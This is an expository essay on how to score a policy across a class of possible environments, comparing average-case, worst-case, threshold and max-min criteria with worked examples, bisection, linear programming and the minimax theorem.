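# Policies that must do well in every environment of a class: threshold, worst-case and max-min formulations

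## Policies, environments and ways to score a policy across a class

In decision theory and reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. An agent that knows its environment can look for the policy with the highest expected utility there, but often the agent does not know its environment. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the example of a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively without knowing how large the benefits and side effects of treatment are. Manski points out that more data may not help, because some uncertainty remains however large the sample grows.

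Anyone choosing a policy for a class of possible environments has to define what doing well across the class means. The criterion could be a high average, the best possible worst case, or a fixed minimum in every environment. These criteria can favour different policies even in a tiny problem.

### Actions, observations and values

In the standard model, the environment sends the agent an observation, the agent sends back an action, and the exchange repeats. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this with a coin game in *Universal Intelligence*. Each round, the player guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

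A policy takes the history and returns the next action, or a probability distribution over actions. "Always guess one head" is a deterministic policy. So is "guess one head for ten rounds, then guess whichever number has come up most often", which uses the history. A randomised policy might roll a die to choose each guess. An environment takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation.

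The meaning of "policy" varies between papers. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, call the history-based rule an "agent" and use "policy" only for a rule that depends on just the latest observation. The wider sense, which includes history-based rules, suits an unknown environment better because a rule without memory cannot learn from earlier rounds.

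A policy π and an environment e together fix the probability of every history. Alexander and colleagues prove that this probability splits into two factors, one from the policy's action probabilities and one from the environment's observation probabilities. Weighting the utility u(h) of each complete history h by its probability gives the value of the policy in that environment:

V(π, e) = Σₕ P_π(h) · P_e(h) · u(h)

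In the coin game, "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round on average if the coins are fair. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, that policy averages 18 cents, while "always guess two" averages 81 cents.

Before policies can be compared across environments, the utility function must define how rewards at different times count toward a policy's value. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with one that averages 0.2 during 80 rounds of exploration and then earns 1.0 every round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Which agent did better depends on the horizon, or on how steeply the utility function discounts later rewards. That value must also exist. If an environment alternates rewards of 1 and −1 forever, the running total never converges, and Alexander and colleagues exclude such environments.

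### One policy, many values

The environment class E is the set of environments the agent might face. In the coin game it could contain every possible bias of the coins. Legg and Hutter use the far larger class of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Running one policy in every environment in E produces a list of values, one for each environment.

One policy seldom has the best entry in every environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study the class of all transition probabilities over n states and m actions, with a reward that depends on the state. They prove that each of the mⁿ deterministic policies without memory is optimal in an equal share of the class. With three states and two actions, each policy's share is one eighth. The proof uses symmetry, since exchanging the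 effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is.

A policy with memory can do better by learning which environment it is in, but memory doesn't always help. Suppose the first move, left or right, fixes all later rewards, and the class contains one environment where left is better and one where right is better. Then nothing the agent learns from its first move can improve its later rewards.

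The difficulty arises even in a one-shot problem that involves no learning. The agent acts once, without observing anything first, and E contains only two environments, A and B. The agent can choose from three deterministic policies.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 2 |
| T | 2 | 4 |
| U | 3 | 3 |

The agent can also randomise. If it plays S with probability p and T otherwise, its expected utility is 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p in A and 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p in B.

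The same averaging works for policies that run over many steps, provided the agent draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. Suppose an environment pays 1 if the first two moves match. "Always left" and "always right" are each worth 1 there, and so is a single coin flip between them. An agent that flips a new coin before every move gets only 1/2. Alexander and colleagues show that an ordinary history-based policy can reproduce the single draw exactly. If the members πᵢ have weights wᵢ, the policy takes action y after history h with probability

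Σᵢ wᵢ P_πᵢ(hy) / Σᵢ wᵢ P_πᵢ(h)

where hy is the history h followed by y. The effect is that of Bayes' rule: after a first move to the left, all the weight sits on "always left", and the second move is left as well. The value of this policy in every environment is the weighted average of its members' values.

### Three rules for comparing lists

A policy dominates another if its value is at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the advice to respect dominance is almost universally accepted, but there is no clearly best way to choose among undominated options. Dominance cannot rank S, T and U, because each beats each of the others in one of the two environments. Choosing among them requires a rule that turns each policy's list of values into a single score.

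The average-case rule takes a prior ζ, a probability distribution over the environments in E, and scores a policy by its expected value under that prior:

average(π) = Σₑ ζ(e) · V(π, e)

The worst-case rule keeps only the lowest entry in the list:

lowest(π) = minₑ V(π, e)

The threshold rule sets a level t and gives a yes or a no:

π passes if V(π, e) ≥ t for every e in E

With equal weights on A and B, the averages of S, T and U are 6, 3 and 3, and their minimums are 2, 2 and 3. S has the highest average but ties with T for the lowest minimum, while U has the highest minimum. (U leads only among the deterministic policies, because a suitable mixture of S and T beats it in both environments.) No further fact about S, T or U would settle whether to rank them by average or by minimum.

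The threshold rule sorts policies into those that pass and those that fail, without ranking them further. The threshold may also vary by environment, with a function g(e) in place of t. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a varying threshold, but it varies the goal and holds the environment fixed. For every goal in a set, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could reach, where δ is the permitted failure rate. The paper assumes an agent that meets this requirement and derives what its policy reveals about the environment. Whether such an agent exists is a separate question, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that no universal agent can keep a non-trivial guarantee uniformly over a universal set of goals.

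### What the rules take for granted

The average is only as good as the prior, and even equal weights, which look neutral, depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives a small example. One option yields 8 in the first state of the world and 2 in the second, and its rival yields 1 and 7. With equal weights the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. If the second state is split into two duplicates with the same payoffs, there are three equally weighted states, the averages become 4 and 5, and the rival wins.

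Equal weights also cannot be used when the class is a countably infinite list, because they could not add up to 1. Legg and Hutter therefore weight each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each additional bit halves the weight. A chess computer scores poorly on the resulting average, however well it plays, because it does badly in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, which they describe as generally considered rational. Manski rejects this justification because he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and he doubts that a preference for simplicity leads to good decisions. His objection seems to me to concern whether the average should be used to guide a choice, not how to compute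 it.

 Two people can agree on every figure in the calculation and still part ways over the prior.

The minimum needs no prior, and duplicating a state leaves it unchanged. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, suggested it for cases where the decision maker has no subjective distribution over the states. He counted losses, so his version is minimax: make the largest expected loss as small as possible. As *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) recounts, Leonard Savage found this unduly conservative and in 1951 proposed working with regret instead, which is the best value attainable in an environment minus the value the policy attains there:

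regret(π, e) = max_π′ V(π′, e) − V(π, e)

The minimum also has a drawback, because it discards every entry but the lowest. A policy worth 3 in both environments ties with one worth 3 in A and 100 in B, although the second dominates the first.

John Milnor was comparing such rules by their axioms as early as 1951, in *Games Against Nature*, and Gustafsson proves that no rule can have all the properties one might want. Two options worth (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two states, neither more probable than the other, are equally good by symmetry. Splitting the second state into duplicates turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which are still equally good if splitting makes no difference. A third option worth (2, 2, 1) is (1, 2, 2) with two states exchanged, so by symmetry those two are equally good. If adding or removing options never changes a comparison, (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) must then be equally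 good as well. But (2, 2, 1) dominates (2, 1, 1), so at least one of the assumptions must be dropped. The average with equal weights violates indifference to splitting, and the minimum violates dominance. I don't read this as a case for either rule, but it weakens the complaint that only the average depends on how one describes the problem.

How to score a policy across a class depends partly on whether the agent has any probabilities to average with. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty over possibilities to which the agent assigns no probabilities. The usual illustration is an urn of 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. An agent is in this state if it assigns no probability at all to drawing red, but not if it weakly holds that the probability is about one half. Gustafsson prefers the word "ignorance", because "uncertainty" also covers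 gambles with known odds. In an intermediate case, a planner might be able to put only lower and upper bounds on the probabilities. For that situation, *Econometrics For Decision Making* lists the rule of maximising the lowest average that the bounds allow.

### Scores as a filter on policies

A score across environments can also be used to select a set of policies. Alex Altair, a co-author of the mutual-information result above, does this to formalise the agent structure problem. The problem is whether a policy that performs well in a wide range of environments must also work like an agent internally, with a model of the world, a way of planning and some representation of what it values.

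Altair runs every policy in a class in every environment for t steps and assigns each policy a single number, perf(π, t). He leaves the scoring rule open. It should presumably give a lower score to a policy whose every outcome is worse than every outcome of another, but he commits to little else. He considers expected utility under a prior the most natural choice and suspects that something weaker would do. The filter then keeps the policies that reach a required level r:

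POL(t, r) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r }

Giant look-up tables, which list an action for every possible sequence of observations, could pass this filter without any internal structure of interest. Altair therefore adds an upper limit on the length of a policy's description, since the number of rows in such a table grows exponentially with time. He hopes for a theorem about how much agent structure the remaining policies must have, but has not yet stated it as a precise conjecture.

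Leaving perf open is reasonable at that stage, but the choice of perf determines which policies any such theorem would apply to. If perf is a policy's lowest value across the class, the policy passes only if it scores at least r in every environment. In the one-shot example with r = 3, S, T and U all pass under the uniform average, but only U passes under the minimum. With r = 4, only S passes under the average, and none of the three passes under the minimum.

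## Requiring a threshold value in every environment

An agent that knows whether it is in A or B can earn at least 4 in either, by playing S in A for 10 and T in B for 4. Without that knowledge, it must use one policy in both environments, and no policy earns at least 4 in both. To earn 4 in B, it must always play T, because any chance of playing S or U lowers its expected value there below 4. But T earns only 2 in A.

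### One policy for the whole class

The sentence "the agent can reach 4 in every environment" could describe either agent. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", its weak reading is

∀e ∃π: V(π, e) ≥ t

which allows a different policy for each environment. The threshold requirement puts the policy first:

∃π ∀e: V(π, e) ≥ t

If one policy reaches t in every environment, then each environment has a policy that reaches t, so the threshold requirement implies the weak reading. The example satisfies only the weak reading at t = 4, but it satisfies both at t = 3. A policy that plays S with probability p and T otherwise earns 2 + 8p in A and 4 − 2p in B, so it reaches 3 in both environments for any p from 0.125 to 0.5.

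The max–min inequality expresses the same relation in terms of values:

sup_π inf_e V(π, e) ≤ inf_e sup_π V(π, e)

The least upper bound (sup) and greatest lower bound (inf) replace the maximum and minimum when no policy or environment attains them. The inequality holds because a policy's lowest value over the class is at most its value in any one environment, which is at most the best value attainable there. In the example, the right side is 4, the smaller of 10 and 4, and the left side is 3.6, as calculated below. For any threshold above 3.6 and up to 4, some policy meets it in each environment, but no single policy meets it in all of them.

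The gap between the two readings exists because the agent must act before its observations have identified the environment. If the agent received a signal before acting that differed between A and B, the gap would close, because a single policy could play S after one signal and T after the other, earning 10 and 4.

Mixing the policies that are best in each environment closes as much of the gap as possible for S and T, but it can fail to do so in other cases. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, study agents that see only part of the state of their surroundings and start from one of several possible states, without knowing which. In their one-step example, the reward is 1 or 0. Action b is best from one starting state and action a from the other, and an even mixture of a and b guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. An even mixture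 of two further actions, c and d, guarantees 0.75, although neither is best from either state.

The search can be limited to small mixtures, because Brice and colleagues prove that if some policy reaches a threshold in all of n environments, then a mixture of at most n deterministic policies does too. Each deterministic policy has one value per environment, so it corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space, and the mixtures form the convex hull of these points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the hull is a mixture of at most n + 1 of the original points. Raising all n values equally until the point reaches the hull's boundary puts it on a face of lower dimension, where n of the original points are enough.

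### Finding the highest threshold

The left side of the inequality above is the max-min value, v*. Asking whether a policy can meet a threshold t is almost the same as asking whether v* ≥ t.

The value v* is the least upper bound of the policies' lowest values. If some policy reaches t in every environment, its lowest value is at least t, so v* ≥ t. Conversely, if v* > t, some policy has a lowest value above t and therefore meets the threshold. If v* = t, a policy meets the threshold only if its lowest value equals v*, and there may be no such policy.

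With finitely many environments and finitely many deterministic policies to mix, some policy always attains v*. The mixing weights form a closed and bounded set, and the lowest value across environments varies continuously with the weights, so it reaches its maximum on that set. This result applies to Brice and colleagues' setting because they use a fixed, finite horizon. They define their threshold problem as deciding whether v* ≥ t, then restate it as deciding whether one policy earns at least t from every starting state.

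Without a fixed horizon, there may be no policy that attains v*. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, describe a card game in which the player must name the more common of two card types. One type has twice as many copies as the other, so each draw shows the common type with probability 2/3. The player may draw as often as they like before guessing. Naming the type that has come up most often wins with probability 0.67 after one draw, 0.74 after three and 0.79 after five, whichever type is the common one. With enough draws the probability gets as close to 1 as the player wants, so v* = 1. A policy can therefore meet any threshold below 1, but no policy wins with certainty, because any finite sequence of draws is possible whichever type is more common. The winning probability is not a continuous function of the policy here. As the number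 of draws grows, the policies approach "keep drawing forever", which never guesses and so never wins.

By the equivalence, v* can be computed by asking whether some policy meets a given threshold. The search starts with a threshold that some policy meets and one that no policy meets, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval in which the answer changes. In the example, S meets 2 and no policy meets 4, so the search can start by testing 3.

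| Threshold tested | p needed in A | p allowed in B | Can a policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 0.125 | at most 0.5 | yes |
| 3.5 | at least 0.188 | at most 0.25 | yes |
| 3.75 | at least 0.219 | at most 0.125 | no |
| 3.625 | at least 0.203 | at most 0.188 | no |
| 3.5625 | at least 0.195 | at most 0.219 | yes |

Five tests narrow v* to between 3.5625 and 3.625, and twenty would narrow it to an interval about two millionths wide. Algebra gives the exact value, 3.6. A suitable p exists when (t − 2)/8 ≤ (4 − t)/2, which simplifies to t ≤ 3.6, and at t = 3.6 the only choice is p = 0.2. Giving U some weight cannot raise this value, because the mixture with p = 0.2 does better than U in both environments.

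Each test in a bisection still requires deciding whether any policy meets the threshold in every environment. This is easy with two environments and one action but can be very hard with long horizons and partial observation.

### Thresholds that differ by environment

A single threshold requires the same value in A and B, although a policy can achieve much more in A. The max-min policy earns 3.6 in each, which is 90% of the best attainable value in B but only 36% of the best in A. Someone who wants to require more in A can set a separate threshold g(e) for each environment e.

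The argument from the previous section carries over if the surplus V(π, e) − g(e) replaces the value. A policy meets the requirement exactly when its lowest surplus is at least zero, so it is enough to find the policy that maximises

minₑ [V(π, e) − g(e)]

and check the sign of the result. Take g(A) = 6 and g(B) = 3. The surplus is 8p − 4 in A and 1 − 2p in B. The first expression is non-negative for p ≥ 0.5 and the other for p ≤ 0.5, so only p = 0.5 passes, with no surplus in either environment. Raising either level by any amount would make the requirement impossible. The policy with p = 0.2, which is best under a uniform threshold, misses the level in A by 2.4.

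Levels can also be proportional to what each environment offers, as in the guarantee that Richens and colleagues assume for goals. If the agent must earn a fraction f of the best attainable value, it needs 10f in A and 4f in B. The highest attainable fraction is 9/13, or about 69%, at p = 8/13, where the agent earns about 6.9 in A and 2.8 in B. (Setting each level a fixed amount below the best attainable value instead turns the requirement into a limit on regret.)

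Each of these examples describes a family of requirements that become harder as one number rises, and bisection works on any such family. For a fixed level of difficulty, the policies that pass form a convex set, because a mixture of two passing policies also passes. A score with this property at every level is called quasiconcave, and maximising it is the same as minimising its negative, which is quasiconvex. Agrawal and Boyd point out that bisection can solve many such problems efficiently by solving a sequence of convex problems, even when the original problem is not convex.

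Setting the threshold levels too high can make learning infeasible. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers robust Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends on the current state and action, and the agent knows only a set that contains the transition probabilities. If the benchmark is the best action in hindsight, regret must grow exponentially with the horizon in some of these processes. The paper instead uses the max-min value as the benchmark, which avoids that impossibility result without giving the agent any more information.

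Vanessa Kosoy, who originated infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning under Knightian uncertainty, has stated a much more general result. It concerns a sequence of functions g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ ≤ …, each of which assigns every environment a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent wants a policy that meets the thresholds set by gₙ in every environment, for the largest n it can. According to Kosoy's theorem, under mild assumptions about the functions, maximising n is equivalent to solving a single max-min problem. A continuous parameter can replace n. Kosoy described the theorem as unpublished and gave neither the exact assumptions nor a proof, so it deserves less weight than the elementary equivalence above.

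The max-min problem in the theorem may multiply the value in each environment by a weight and add a constant before taking the minimum. The examples with S and T fit this pattern because subtracting g(e) changes the constant and dividing by the best attainable value changes the weight.

A version of the claim has a short proof if some requirement n* is the hardest that any policy meets. Each policy gets a score in each environment, equal to its surplus over level n* there, and one extra score that is always zero. The lowest score is zero for policies that meet requirement n* and negative for all others, so maximising the lowest score selects exactly the policies that maximise n. But writing down this max-min problem requires knowing n* beforehand, so the proof shows that the problem exists without making the policy easier to find.

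Kosoy brought up the theorem in reply to an objector who saw nothing that forces an agent with Knightian uncertainty to assume the worst, and who suspected that assuming the best would yield the same results. Kosoy answered that maximising the minimum gives a guarantee: if the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and those hypotheses are learnable, a sufficiently patient agent earns at least the corresponding amount. Assuming the best gives no comparable guarantee. This is a good reason to maximise the minimum for anyone who wants a guarantee, and the theorem, if correct, would extend that reason to guarantees of almost any form. Neither the argument nor the theorem gives a reason to prefer a guarantee to a high average.

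### When the class is too narrow

How demanding a requirement is depends on the class of environments as well as on the threshold levels. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops. If the class contains only these mazes and the policy only has to reach the end, then "stay against the left wall" succeeds in every environment. It meets the highest possible threshold without a map, a plan or any memory of where it has been. Adding mazes with loops makes the same threshold much harder to meet, because the policy can end up following a wall that closes on itself and going round in circles.

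A lookup table can meet the threshold in every environment just as easily when the class and the horizon are both finite. Altair excludes lookup tables by limiting description length, but one can instead enlarge the class until it contains more cases than the table has rows.

A researcher who writes as winter cross pursues that idea in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*. The setting is an endless sequence of finite environments E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, where each contains all the states and transitions of the one before and adds new ones around them. The policy receives a goal and a starting state, and the number of such pairs grows with the environment. Its performance in Eₙ is the sum of its success probabilities over all the pairs c available there:

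perfₙ(π) = Σ_c P(success | π, c)

A lookup-table policy has finitely many rows and plays one default action whenever no row applies. Its rows can mention only finitely many pairs, say k of them. On every other pair the policy plays the default action at every step, exactly as a policy with no table would. Since each of the k pairs adds at most 1 to the sum,

perfₙ(table) ≤ k + perfₙ(default action only)

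Suppose Eₙ has n pairs and the default action alone succeeds on one pair in ten. A table that covers 1,000 pairs adds at most 1,000 successes. If n is a million, the default action succeeds on 100,000 pairs, so the table policy succeeds on at most 101,000. A policy that learned a general pattern might succeed on all million.

A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every single-action policy therefore cannot be a lookup table. The post assumes that a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, implements the policy. The policy must assign infinitely many inputs to each of at least two actions. The automaton can do this only by revisiting states, so it must contain loops that lead to each of those actions. This is very little structure. A policy that chooses between two actions by whether its input's length is even or odd also has it, and nobody would say that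 such a policy models its environment.

The result also concerns summed success and doesn't settle the worst case. A policy that always succeeds on half the pairs and always fails on the rest has a sum that grows as fast as any, but its minimum is zero. The same reasoning leads to a worst-case version. Outside its k pairs, the table policy succeeds exactly as often as its default action. If every single-action policy falls below a threshold t on infinitely many pairs, then every finite lookup table also falls below t on some pair that its rows do not cover, so no such table can meet the threshold everywhere.

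### When the class is too broad

The class cannot be enlarged indefinitely, because no policy can meet the threshold in every environment of a broad enough class. A single environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does rules out any uniform threshold above zero. Setting a separate threshold g(e) for each environment solves this problem, since g(e) can be zero where no reward is possible. Separate thresholds help less with traps, which are mistakes that the agent cannot undo.

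There is such a trap in the pair of environments where the first move, left or right, fixes all later rewards. In one environment, left leads to Heaven, worth 1, and right leads to Hell, worth 0. In the other they are swapped, and the agent cannot tell which environment it is in before it moves. If it goes left with probability q, its value is q in the first environment and 1 − q in the second. It therefore cannot guarantee more than 1/2, although an agent that knew which environment it was in could get 1.

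Learning theorists call a class of environments learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount rate, comes arbitrarily close to the best attainable value in every environment as the agent becomes more patient. No class that contains both button environments is learnable, so the class of all environments isn't learnable. A class is learnable if, for example, each environment has finitely many states and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other with certainty. Every mistake is then reversible, and the value lost to it becomes a smaller share of the total as the agent becomes more patient.

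The real world does not satisfy the condition, since death is irreversible. Some researchers would narrow the class to environments in which an agent can learn about a danger before it arrives. They note that people inherit knowledge from earlier generations and can know that a nuclear war would be bad without starting one. Critics reply that an agent must foresee some dangers from the beginning, and that a policy with guarantees only for environments where mistakes are recoverable may be unsafe in one where they are not. They would keep environments with traps in the class and give up the demand for near-optimal performance in every environment. Their worry seems justified for any decision where a single mistake could be fatal, because a guarantee that assumes mistakes are recoverable does not apply there.

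Whether a class contains a trap also depends on how one describes the uncertainty. If a fair coin inside a single environment decides which button leads to Heaven, the best attainable value in that environment is 1/2, and pressing either button attains it. The agent faces the same buttons with the same lack of information as before, but it now meets the highest possible level, because moving the uncertainty from the choice of environment into the environment itself has lowered that level.

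A class can be too broad even when every mistake is reversible. Suppose an agent guesses coin flips, and its value is the fraction it gets right. In one class, each environment has a coin with a fixed bias, and one face comes up with probability at least 0.6. In a wider class, one face still has probability at least 0.6 on every flip, but the favoured face may change between flips. An agent that knew the biases could be right at least 60% of the time in any environment of either class.

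With fixed coins, the policy of guessing whichever face has come up more often so far comes close to that in every environment. (Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips, leads to the same guesses.) Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from its expectation, shows that the chance of the wrong face being ahead or level after n flips is at most e^(−0.02n). Adding up these chances shows that the policy loses at most about 10 correct guesses in total, however long it plays. Over 1,100 flips it therefore meets a threshold of 0.59 in every environment of the class.

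With changing coins, no policy can meet a threshold above 0.5, because the agent cannot rely on past flips to predict the next one. If a fair coin chooses the favoured face before every flip, the outcomes are as unpredictable as fair flips, and any policy is right half the time on average. Every policy must therefore score 0.5 or less on at least one sequence of biases, and that sequence is an environment in the class.

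Whoever chooses the class must therefore decide whether the unknown part of the environment stays fixed or can change at every step. Brice and colleagues warn that allowing change at every step can make a model needlessly conservative when the real environment is fixed. For the coins, this lowers the guaranteed accuracy over 1,100 flips by 9 percentage points.

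## Max-min as a game against the choice of environment

No policy can guarantee more than 0.5 on the changing coins, because every policy averages 0.5 when a fair coin picks the favoured face. The argument carries over to any class of environments. A policy's lowest value is at most its average under any prior ζ, and that average is at most the best average that any policy attains under ζ:

minₑ V(π, e) ≤ Σₑ ζ(e) V(π, e) ≤ max_π′ Σₑ ζ(e) V(π′, e)

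Every prior therefore gives an upper bound on the max-min value v*. For the environments A and B, equal weights give a bound of 6, since S averages 6 under them, and putting all the weight on B gives a bound of 4. Both exceed 3.6, the most that any policy guarantees. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that some prior gives a bound of exactly 3.6.

### An imagined opponent

The max-min problem becomes a zero-sum game if an adversary picks the environment. The agent picks a policy π, and the adversary picks an environment e without seeing π. The agent then gains V(π, e), and the adversary loses the same amount.

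If neither side randomises, their best replies form a cycle. The agent's best reply to B is T, the adversary's best reply to T is A, the agent's best reply to A is S, and the adversary's best reply to S is B. If the agent must commit to one deterministic policy, its best choice is U, which guarantees 3. If the adversary must commit to one environment and announce it, its best choice is B, where the agent can still earn 4.

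The agent can also draw its policy at random, and the adversary can draw the environment at random, which amounts to choosing a prior over environments. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) distinguish between a prior that expresses the agent's beliefs and one that is an opponent's move. They also point out that an adversary who already knows the policy gains nothing by randomizing. An average over environments is never below the lowest value among them, so the adversary can pick the worst environment. Randomizing helps only an adversary who must commit before learning the policy.

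The environment usually has no interest in the agent's failure, so calling it an adversary can mislead. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, set up the same game between an experimenter and Nature, and conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose. He thought it reasonable enough to act as if it did, because the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice. The guarantee holds without that assumption, because U earns 3 in both A and B however the real environment came about. The adversary is a way of calculating the guarantee, and whether to care about guarantees is a separate question.

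### The linear program

With finitely many policies πᵢ and environments e, finding the best lottery for the agent is a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. The unknowns are the weights xᵢ on the policies and the guaranteed value v:

maximise v

subject to Σᵢ xᵢ V(πᵢ, e) ≥ v for every e in E, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0

For S, T and U, the constraints for the two environments are

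A: 10x_S + 2x_T + 3x_U ≥ v

B: 2x_S + 4x_T + 3x_U ≥ v

Putting all the weight on U gives v = 3. Putting weight 0.2 on S and 0.8 on T makes both left sides 3.6. To check that nothing does better, multiply the first constraint by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, and add them:

3.6x_S + 3.6x_T + 3x_U ≥ v

The weights sum to 1, so the left side is at most 3.6, and it is less than 3.6 if U has any weight. So no lottery can guarantee more than 3.6, and any lottery that guarantees 3.6 gives U no weight.

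The multipliers 0.2 and 0.8 are themselves a prior on A and B. Looking for the multipliers that give the tightest bound leads to a second linear program, the dual of the first:

minimise w

subject to Σₑ ζ(e) V(πᵢ, e) ≤ w for every πᵢ, Σₑ ζ(e) = 1 and every ζ(e) ≥ 0

The two programs have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) discusses the connection between this theorem and the minimax theorem.

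Hand calculations often use a shorter form of the first program. If v is positive, dividing every weight by v gives new unknowns yᵢ = xᵢ/v, which sum to 1/v. Maximising v then means minimising the sum of the yᵢ while keeping each environment's total at 1 or more. In the example, y_S = 1/18 and y_T = 4/18, so 1/v = 5/18 and v = 3.6. When some values are negative, one can first add a constant to all of them, as Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* does for a small betting game. This raises the value of the game by that constant and leaves the best lotteries unchanged.

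With many steps, the program becomes too large to write out. An agent that chooses between two actions at each of five steps, and sees one of two observations after each action, has to plan for 31 situations, so it has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid listing them by searching over priors, using a method that finds the best policy for any given prior. They apply the search to regret, but it also works for values.

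In the example, suppose the search first tries a weight of 0.5 on A. The best policy at that weight is S, which earns more in A than in B, so any larger weight on A would raise the ceiling, and the search can discard every weight above 0.5. At 0.25, S is still best, with an average of 4, so the search discards everything above 0.25. At 0.125, T is best, with an average of 3.75. T earns more in B, so the search discards the smaller weights. Three queries have narrowed the weight to between 0.125 and 0.25. With more environments, each query cuts away part of a higher-dimensional set of priors. Each cut removes at least a third of the remaining set, with high probability.

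### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides always meet when both players have finitely many options to mix:

max_x minₑ Σᵢ xᵢ V(πᵢ, e) = min_ζ maxᵢ Σₑ ζ(e) V(πᵢ, e)

On the left, the agent commits to a lottery and the adversary replies, while on the right, the adversary commits to a prior and the agent replies. Both sides equal the value of the game. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, stress that each player can secure this value even if the other knows its strategy. In the example, the agent could publish the weights 0.2 and 0.8 and lose nothing, since the lottery earns 3.6 in both A and B.

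A prior that attains the minimum on the right is a least favourable prior. If A has probability q, then S averages 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q, T averages 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q, and U always averages 3.

| Probability of A | S | T | U | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

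The best average is lowest where the lines for S and T cross, at q = 0.2. The agent also plays S with probability 0.2, but the two probabilities are equal only because S happens to earn in B what T earns in A. If T earned 1 in A instead of 2, the agent would play S with probability 3/11, and the least favourable prior would give A probability 2/11.

Infinite sets need further conditions. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a version that covers many of them. Both players choose from convex sets, at least one of which is compact (in finite-dimensional space, this means closed and bounded). The payoff must be quasiconcave in the agent's choice, meaning that for any given level, the choices with a payoff at least that high form a convex set. It must also be quasiconvex in the adversary's choice, meaning that the choices that keep the payoff at or below any given level form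 a convex set. The payoff need not be continuous, but it must not jump down at the limit of a sequence of the agent's choices, or up at the limit of a sequence of the adversary's choices.

These conditions always hold for a finite class of n environments with bounded values, however many policies there are. Each policy can be represented by its list of n values, and the mixtures of policies then form the convex hull of these lists in n-dimensional space. The priors form a compact convex set, and the average Σₑ ζ(e) V(π, e) is continuous and linear in each of the list and the prior. The highest guarantee therefore equals the lowest ceiling, although there may be no policy that attains this guarantee.

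### Best for one prior, but not conversely

When a max-min policy π* and a least favourable prior ζ* both exist, π* is also a best policy for ζ*, because its average under ζ* is at least its lowest value, v*, and no policy averages more than v* under ζ*. Wald stated the statistical version of this result, that under weak restrictions a minimax solution is a Bayes solution for a least favourable prior. A Bayes solution is a decision rule with the lowest average loss under some prior.

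The converse fails. Under the prior with q = 0.2, S and T both average 3.6, and so does every mixture of the two. But S earns only 2 in B, and T earns only 2 in A. Of these policies, only the mixture with p = 0.2 guarantees 3.6. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn of the same problem in reinforcement learning, where every prior has a deterministic best policy but the max-min policy may have to be a mixture of several best policies.

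A small error in the prior makes this worse. At q = 0.21, S averages 3.68 and T averages 3.58, so S alone is best, but its guarantee is 2. Maximising the average can therefore miss the max-min policy even when the least favourable prior has been computed to high accuracy. Wald gave a test for this mistake. If a policy is best for some prior, and its lowest value equals its average under that prior, then the policy is max-min and the prior is least favourable. Under the least favourable prior, S fails the test because its lowest value is 2 and its average is 3.6, while the mixture passes.

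The least favourable prior should not be read as the max-min agent's belief about which environment is real, because it depends on what the policies earn. If S earned 20 in A instead of 10, the lines would cross at q = 0.1 and the prior would make A half as probable, but a higher reward in A should not change anyone's estimate of whether A is the real environment. The prior can also be useless as a guide to action. If one environment in the class gives zero reward under every policy, and no reward is negative, a least favourable prior can put all its weight on that environment, and every policy is then optimal under that prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues call such solutions absurd and work mainly with regret for this reason.

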